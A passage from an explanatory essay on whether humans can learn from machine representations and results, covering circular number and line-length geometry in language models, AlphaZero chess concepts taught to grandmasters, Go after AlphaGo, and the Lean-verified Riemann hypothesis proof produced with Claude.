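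*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows why the missing step matters. The study found that when Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models, is asked "what month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. It does this instead of moving halfway round a circle, even though language models represent the months as a circle in calendar order.

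They located the layer where the model combines the month with the number and found no circle of months there for the answer, which appeared only several layers later. They then copied the activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to output 14, and it never output a month in such experiments. Even for some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often calculated the correct total of 30 but failed to convert it to a month.

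The model adds using circles that repeat at intervals such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as in the helix. It also represents the months as a circle that repeats every 12, but it doesn't use that circle for addition. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer, in groups that each handle one kind of circle.

A neat arrangement of numbers does not guarantee good arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave patterns appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models, but that only some models arrange the numbers so that a simple calculation can separate them by their remainders after division. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small Llama model with improved circular representations of numbers still failed to add numbers with more digits. The paper also describes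 earlier evidence that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb instead of one general method. A circular representation that works for numbers up to 100 could well be one of those rules.

### Measuring a line of text

The most detailed study of a curved representation concerns predicting where a line of text ends. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a language model has to make this prediction to continue them. A person can see how much room is left, but a model receives text as numbered chunks called tokens, and the numbers don't indicate how many characters each chunk contains.

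*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. In the main example, lines hold about 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit on the current one.

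The researchers first tested guesses about what the model might represent, but made little progress. They then used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 10 million features, and found ten that tracked the length of the current line. One was active when the line was between about 35 and 55 characters long, and another between 45 and 65. The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of one continuous curve.

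To find the curve, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each length from 1 to 150 characters, which gave 150 points in a space with very many dimensions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. Six directions contained 95% of the variation. They couldn't draw six dimensions, so they drew two three-dimensional views. In one the curve resembles a helix, and in the other it twists in a more complicated way.

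Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Erasing the space substantially harmed the model's performance only where the text called for a new line. In the "aluminum" example, the team replaced the part of the activations that represented 42 characters with the average for another length. The model then broke the line or continued it as if the line had that other length.

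The curve makes sense as a compromise. It bends through six dimensions, so neighbouring lengths have similar representations and distant lengths have distinct ones. Along a straight line, 150 positions would either be too close together to tell apart or stretch over an enormous range. Giving each length its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary.

The curve also makes comparison easy. The model represents the maximum width on a second curve, and one of its components in effect rotates the two curves so that each length lines up with a slightly greater width. A close match means the line is nearly full. A single component gives much the same signal with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several with different offsets. Finally, it represents the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. On a graph with those two quantities as its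 axes, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

The explanation also helped the researchers cause errors in the model's predictions. Some of the components that count characters also respond to the symbol "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. When they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

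Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they left much unstudied, including how the model works out the line width from several earlier lines and how it handles uncertainty. Later work suggests that the helix is a simplification. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained to arrange its character counts on an ideal helix and the other trained directly on breaking lines. The first misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average and the second by 4.6. The second had the advantage of training on the task itself, but the gap may also reflect structure that the ideal helix lacks.

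Curves and surfaces like these appear to be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds them for concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature, and shows that moving the activations along the curve also changes the model's output smoothly. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a spherical map of the night sky from the activations of most of the large open models they tested. In the better models, the map's typical error was 12° to 21°, about the width of a hand or two held at arm's length. The map is crude, and the models may not use it.

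### What the pictures contributed

Many of these researchers got their first idea from pictures. They reduced hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two or three, saw a circle or a spring, and guessed what it was for. Other ideas came from sources besides visual intuition. Stander's team note that even their one-layer network was too large to visualise all at once, and their main clue came from a bar chart of one neuron's values. The line-length curve came from a list of features. The researchers then tested each idea with algebra and experiments on the network. These methods work as well in six dimensions as in two, so the limit in premise 2 was no obstacle here.

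The pictures could mislead because a projection leaves out some dimensions. Viewed from above, for example, the helix shows 3 and 13 at the same point. The plots can also omit a small, steady signal that determines the network's output, because principal component analysis selects the directions with the most variation.

The ripples in the line-length curve come from squeezing many distinct positions into few dimensions. They would appear for almost any quantity, so the bends are not evidence that those lengths are special, although a viewer might read them that way. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripples by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest.

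Simplifying too far can hide the shape altogether. A straight-line formula that predicted the number of characters from the model's activations accounted for 98.5% of the variation. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the model counts along a line and been unable to explain the rotation.

The obstacle here was mostly human capacity, because no one can follow 512 neurons at once. Researchers overcame it by finding a short description of what the neurons do together. People can understand all the methods they found. The clock method uses school trigonometry. The pizza method was new to the researchers, so it may have existed only in machines until 2023, but anyone can now learn it using a clock face.

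The choice of cases favours this result, though. Stander's team could test every possible input and draw on a century of mathematics about the task. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and the line-length team warn that their geometric approach becomes difficult when nobody knows in advance which quantity a curve might represent. For most concepts in a large language model, nobody has a list of candidate quantities to try.

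## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Researchers without a list of quantities to try can search a network for anything it uses that people don't, then see whether anyone can learn it. The most direct attempt so far was in chess. Centuries of recorded games show what people know about the game, and programs have been able to beat world champions since the 1990s, so the programs may contain something worth learning.

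### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search then explores likely moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to and focusing on the lines that look best.

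The network's weights start random, so AlphaZero's first games against itself are nonsense. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will favour and which side will win. A better network improves the next searches, which give the network better moves to learn from.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had learned anything like human chess knowledge (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They took positions from human games and calculated the values of many familiar concepts in each, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. For each concept, they then looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations that would predict its value. These sums predicted many of the concepts well, though not perfectly. Sums fitted to an untrained network did much worse, so AlphaZero's network must have learned to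 compute something close to these concepts.

For many concepts, the predictions stayed poor until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved sharply. AlphaZero learned the values of the pieces first. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter much to its evaluations only after about 32,000 steps, and it adopted the standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results, and described much the same order. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged what pieces were worth and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. The next versions mainly got better at judging attacks on the king.

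A program with no human teachers rediscovered much of what chess players know, and probably learned other things too. For most concepts, the predictions stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. The later blocks were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the researchers' list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues split the activations in these later blocks into recurring patterns, but couldn't explain most of the patterns.

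### From a line of play to a direction

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched these later layers for concepts that people lack. To check whether they were likely to find any, they first ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5% more. In the layer that chooses moves, the counts were 6,544 and 6,771. The extra directions aren't necessarily concepts, but they suggested where to look for them.

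The researchers next looked for positions that might involve an advanced idea. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something about those positions late in training.

For each position, the tree search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero rates best and other lines that it considered and rated lower. If a single idea lies behind the chosen line, some direction in the activations should score higher along that line than along the others. The researchers looked for the simplest such direction $v$:

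$$\text{minimise }\ |v_1|+|v_2|+\dots+|v_n|\quad\text{so that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the list after $t$ moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Keeping the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries small pushes most of them to zero, so the direction uses few activations. In practice the inequality needs a minimum gap between its two sides, because otherwise a $v$ of all zeros would satisfy it.

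A made-up network with three activations shows how this works:

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 2, 7) | (3, 2, 8) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After move 2 | (6, 4, 7) | (3, 5, 7) | (3, −1, 0) |

Only the first activation is higher along the chosen line both times. With a minimum gap of 1, the simplest answer is $v=(0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives the other two activations zero weight. In the real network, a list has thousands of entries, and each worse line adds more inequalities. A computer can still find the best answer reliably because the problem is convex, which means that if no small change can improve a solution, that solution is the best overall.

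For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Two filters

Most directions found this way are useless because they represent ideas that players already know or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the directions that passed two tests.

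The first was teachability. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the same inequalities. They call these prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but rarely found the right moves in these positions. They measured its agreement with the finished version by

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{test positions where both choose the same move}}{\text{all test positions}}$$

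and used the latest version with an overlap below 0.2. They trained the student to match the finished version's choices on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. A useful concept should raise the overlap by more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second test was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each surviving direction by mixing $k$ basic directions taken from the activations for human games, and then did the same with AlphaZero's games. If $d_k$ is the error that remains after the best possible mixture, then

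$$\text{novelty}_k(v)=d_k(v,\text{human games})-d_k(v,\text{AlphaZero's games})$$

The second test compared how closely AlphaZero's games and human games could each reproduce a direction. A direction passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every $k$ the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first test and 17 or 18 passed both.

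The novelty test compares games, though, not what people understand. Grandmasters may know an idea well even if it seldom comes up in their games, perhaps because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. The score shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, which is a reason to suspect that people don't have the concept, but doesn't prove it.

### The four grandmasters

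The concepts that passed had no names, so the researchers taught them through puzzles, as chess coaches often do. A blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four were current or former world champions.

In the first phase, each grandmaster chose a move in a set of unfamiliar positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

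| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Either way, all four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

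The grandmasters seem to have enjoyed the puzzles. They described ideas as clever and new, but also very complicated, and one called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one puzzle from the opening, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on the square e3, a natural choice because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

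That difference matters a few moves later. In the main line, Black attacks White's queen, and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

Anyone who knows the rules can follow this explanation, and everything in it is familiar to a grandmaster. Players provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, although they rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues accept that the elements are familiar but argue that the combination is new.

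The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a simpler explanation. Strong players often know the relevant idea and even notice it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the variation. On this view, the grandmaster lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate rather than a concept. The obstacle would then be capacity, because too many variations depend on one another for a person to compare them all.

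The blogger's explanation fits this puzzle well, since the bishop move makes sense only to someone who sees the queen sacrifice coming and can tell that it works. It fits the grandmasters' improvement less well, because a few hours of study could hardly make a world champion much better at calculating. Study could teach a champion which strange-looking moves are worth calculating, though, and that would be real learning whether or not it amounts to a new concept.

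### How much the scores prove

The numbers are small enough for luck to matter. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. However, with eight gains, two losses and a total of 11 extra puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. A cruder check counts gains and losses but ignores their size. If the two were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about one time in 18. The evidence for some improvement is fair, but weaker than the published figures suggest.

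A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After the first two phases, the grandmasters knew what kind of puzzle they were facing. A player who had noticed only that the answer was usually a quiet, odd-looking move might have scored better on any set of AlphaZero puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. Chance could also have made the second set of puzzles easier, and the grandmaster who started with no correct answers could only match that score or improve.

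A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers did run this comparison on their student networks, and the networks that studied the prototypes improved more. But those networks also improved more on random positions, so they apparently learned some chess from the prototypes that had little to do with the particular concept, and the grandmasters may have too.

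Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero is also a problem because some of its preferences are accidents of training. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at a well-known opening in which experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 10%. A grandmaster who chose an equally good alternative in a puzzle would get no credit. Leaving out lines with similar ratings reduces this risk, but doesn't guarantee that each puzzle has only one good answer.

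Even if every gain was real, the study couldn't show that people can learn whatever AlphaZero has learned. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because they failed the teaching test. Many were probably noise, but some may have been real ideas that are hard to teach through examples. The search also covered only ideas that a single direction can represent and plans that depend on one idea at a time, so the grandmasters never saw concepts too intricate for this method.

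Passing the filter also doesn't mean that people can learn a concept, because the student was an earlier version of the same program. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve may be alien to people, but with four puzzles before and about four after, bad luck could explain the results just as easily. Schut and colleagues rightly call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. Its results make it likely that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

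### A concept or a skill

The grandmasters learned to choose certain moves, but the researchers had no definition of the underlying concepts to give them. The researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but that description would also fit a great deal of good chess.

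In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside White's own king. The grandmaster explained this plan clearly and called part of it "not natural". But it is hard to see what the plan has in common with luring a pawn to h6, and Schut and colleagues concede that the common element may not be obvious. They also looked at how the new concept relates to familiar ones and found links to control of space and recapturing pieces, which hint at its meaning but don't define it. The grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept, and so may have learned something that nobody has put into words.

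The grandmasters' learning resembles chick sexing before anyone told novices which feature to look for. The pizza method of addition is different because anyone can now state it in a sentence. People have many skills they can't fully describe, and such a skill can count as a concept if a concept is defined as knowledge that helps its holder act. But premise 5 is about whether people can grasp a representation, and a player who finds the right move without being able to say why hasn't given anyone an explanation.

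*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether people have learned a machine concept by showing them new positions and asking them to predict whether the concept is present. The grandmasters only had to find a move, which they might have done through general strength or by guessing what kind of move AlphaZero would play. If they could sort shuffled puzzles by concept, they would have learned what the puzzles in each group have in common, even if they had no name for it. The paper also suggests having a language model teach the concepts, giving examples and setting quizzes to find out what the person has missed.

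### What changed in Go

The grandmasters had a limited time to study. Professional Go players have had years with superhuman programs, and their games are on record.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program called KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the best alternative. A move's quality is then

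$$100\%-(\text{win rate after the best move}-\text{win rate after the actual move})$$

The quality of human Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for who played them and when in the game. Afterwards, they were only about 0.1 percentage points worse.

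The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help. Memorisation probably accounts for part of the change, but players also seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions.

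The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that the quality of play eventually rose by about two percentage points, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

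The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games played since 1600, mainly through the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings changed sharply around 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. A map of openings to a depth of 50 moves shows that some existing groups expanded after 2016, but no new ones appeared. Young Japanese professionals caused a much greater upheaval in the early 1930s, when they introduced new openings without the help of any machine.

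The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Players can choose much better moves within familiar types of opening. Together, the results suggest that Go players mostly refined their judgement of positions they already knew how to reach, rather than adopting an unfamiliar way of playing.

They may also have already been heading in the same direction. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games and found that players had increasingly chosen the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous 37th move, but people could still eventually have found an idea that was so unlikely in any one game.

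### Teaching outside board games

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie called a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it could communicate what it had learned so that people could use it correctly. The paper suggests applying this test to AI in science, by checking whether scientists taught by a machine can then solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. The third phase of the chess study ran this kind of test with puzzles.

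*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Unlike the chess study, it compared groups taught in different ways. One group learned by itself, another received explanations from an automatic system that used a language model, and a third received short explanations written by experts. Participants practised on electrical circuits, then tried two other kinds of problem with a similar structure. The language model's explanations weren't enough to teach the strategy. Experts could already explain it, so the difficulty was in teaching the strategy rather than in the concept being alien to people.

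*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) sets out three conditions for a machine's discovery to spread: people must be able to see that the new strategy is better, learn it and pass it on. Go and chess meet the first condition unusually well, because a better strategy wins games. The paper contrasts them with AlphaFold, which it classes as unlearnable because its predictions haven't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. That label is premature. Teaching a few of AlphaZero's ideas took a purpose-built search, two filters and four of the world's best players, and AlphaFold would need a comparable effort before anyone could call its knowledge unteachable.

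## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The grandmasters could see AlphaZero's moves but had to guess the reasons for them. A mathematical proof gives a reason for every step, so people ought to find it easier to learn from. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code rather than a paper. Software could check the code, but nobody, including Alpöge, had read all of it.

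He had worked on the problem with Claude for six weeks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began in earnest on 6 October, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and reached the proof a day later. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Near the end, Claude supplied key steps that he hadn't mastered, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of them "might make zero sense". A complete argument that no person can explain is close to what premise 5 predicts.

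### What the hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number above 1, such as 7 or 13, whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers grow. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which quotes the New York Times, gives the share of primes as 25% up to 100 but only about 7.8% up to a million. Near a large number $t$, roughly one number in $\ln t$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$:

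$$\pi(x)\approx\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so the estimate is about 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of $x$. Coin tosses behave similarly: the number of heads in a million tosses typically differs from half a million by about 500. The hypothesis implies that the primes, though not random, are spread about as evenly as if chance determined them.

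Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

and extended it to complex numbers, which have two coordinates, a real part and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero determine the error in the prime count. Each zero adds a wave to the count, and if the zero's real part is $\beta$, the wave's height grows roughly like $x^\beta$. Some "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on hardly matter. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. A single zero at 0.7 would eventually cause errors of the order of $x^{0.7}$, which for a trillion is about 250 million, while the square root is only a million.

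Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Hundreds or even thousands of papers start by assuming it, as the number theorist Ken Ono points out in interviews summarised by HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. A proof turns all of those results into theorems, whether or not anybody understands it, but most number theorists wanted to learn from it why the hypothesis is true.

### Knowing without following

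Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel does the checking, which does not require knowing what the proof is about. Suppose a proof contains the statements "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", and concludes that 12 is even. The kernel compares the second statement with the condition in the first, finds that they match and accepts the conclusion. It also requires a proof of both statements, and of everything those proofs rely on, down to a few axioms.

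A longer proof has more of these steps, but no single step is harder to check. If the kernel is right about each one, the last line follows from the axioms, even after 17 million lines. Claude's mistakes don't matter, because the kernel rejects mistaken steps. So a person can know that the result is true by trusting the kernel and reading the final statement.

This could still go wrong in several ways, and other mathematicians spent the next day looking for them. The code might prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement is only a few lines long, but the definitions behind it, including that of the zeta function, take many more. According to a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities,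 reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly.

Someone could also cheat by assuming the result as an axiom, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes a check that a proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that this proof uses only the three standard axioms.

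The last worry is a bug in Lean's kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it can't accept a false proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

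The two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those rules date from a time when a proof could convince people only if some of them had followed it and could explain why the theorem was true. A proof checked in Lean can convince mathematicians even if none of them can explain why the theorem is true. After the announcement, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

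### Thirty-four years of reading

Alpöge said that his attempt to write the proof out for people had run to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading them would take

$$\frac{250{,}000}{20}=12{,}500\ \text{days}\approx 34\ \text{years}$$

or most of a working life. But on 23 November he said that the number was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He finds large numbers funny and hadn't expected anyone to take it literally.

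The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. At 50 lines to a page and 20 pages a day, it would take about 48 years to read. Alpöge admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary.

Code length is a poor guide to how hard a proof is for people to understand. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s in two papers, one written with Richard Taylor, that total about 130 pages, and specialists understood the proof well. The papers rely on a great deal of earlier work and leave out steps that any expert can fill in, while a Lean proof must include every step.

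On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions of the Riemann proof that prove the same five main theorems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes these versions and two attempts to write out the argument in ordinary mathematical language. The reading times below again assume 50 lines to a page and 20 pages a day.

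| Version | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 17.4 million lines | 48 years |
| Shorter code, arranged for readability | about 300,000 lines | 300 days |
| Shortest code | about 76,000 lines | 76 days |
| Written account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | 84 days |
| Written account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | 58 days |

Nobody could properly check research mathematics at 20 pages a day. At one page a day, the two written accounts would take three to five years. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, gave a similar estimate in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, saying that a professional could now read and check the whole proof but would probably need several years.

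Before Alpöge's announcement, Litt had given two reasons why people might not understand a machine's proof. Its explanation might be inadequate, in which case many mathematicians would work on it and AI could help them. Or the proof might be too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. Litt said such a proof would make mathematicians more confident of something they already believed, but otherwise wouldn't change their lives much.

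On 20 November the proof looked too long to work through in a lifetime. Five days later it looked much more like a badly explained proof, since most of its length had come from the way Claude and Alpöge wrote it. The obstacle was length, and people and machines overcame most of it by rewriting the proof. Working through it would still take several years, which is a long time for one theorem.

### Proofs that shrank faster

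In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Its paper was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

Another result from that month concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions involving three variables each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ attempts, which is about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. Faster methods existed, but computer scientists widely assumed that every method's worst-case time grows exponentially with $n$.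 They called this the Exponential Time Hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The Riemann case may differ because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out a stray zero anywhere in an infinite region, whereas one faster method is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and people can study that method by itself. Whatever the reason, a result from a machine isn't necessarily hard to understand, even when it overturns what the experts expected.

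### What mathematicians have found inside

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which contains the easiest part of the Riemann proof to follow. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note's main result, the fourth-power criterion.

Holtz samples a weighted count of certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The value at $j^4$ gets a weight of $4j^3$, which is roughly the gap between $j^4$ and the next fourth power, so the weighted samples together approximate an average over all numbers. The note proves that if this average stays below a certain upper bound, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero off the critical line would add an oscillation large enough to make the average exceed that bound, even when sampled only at fourth powers.

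Holtz doesn't prove that the average stays below the ceiling, and says so. That is the hardest part, and it relies on theta lifts, a known procedure for turning one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. The proof applies these lifts in a chain whose length grows with the square root of the primes involved, so a prime 100 times as large needs a chain ten times as long. Claude appears to have suggested this chain, and Alpöge credited the model with its length, among other steps.

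Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes to elliptic curves, which number theorists have studied for more than a century. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to obtain the estimates behind the ½ in the hypothesis. Rubinstein's full account had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Hipótese de Riemann* (2026).

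Slijepčević, whose team in Zagreb studied the difficult part in more depth, says that at least ten summaries appeared within a day of the announcement but covered only the outer 15% to 20% of the proof. His team worked layer by layer through the construction of the chain, which it calls the theta tower. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. Slijepčević thinks this construction contains the most valuable mathematics. He also says that the key elements of the proof are now well understood, and that mathematicians in Princeton, Paris and elsewhere are working on it with his team.

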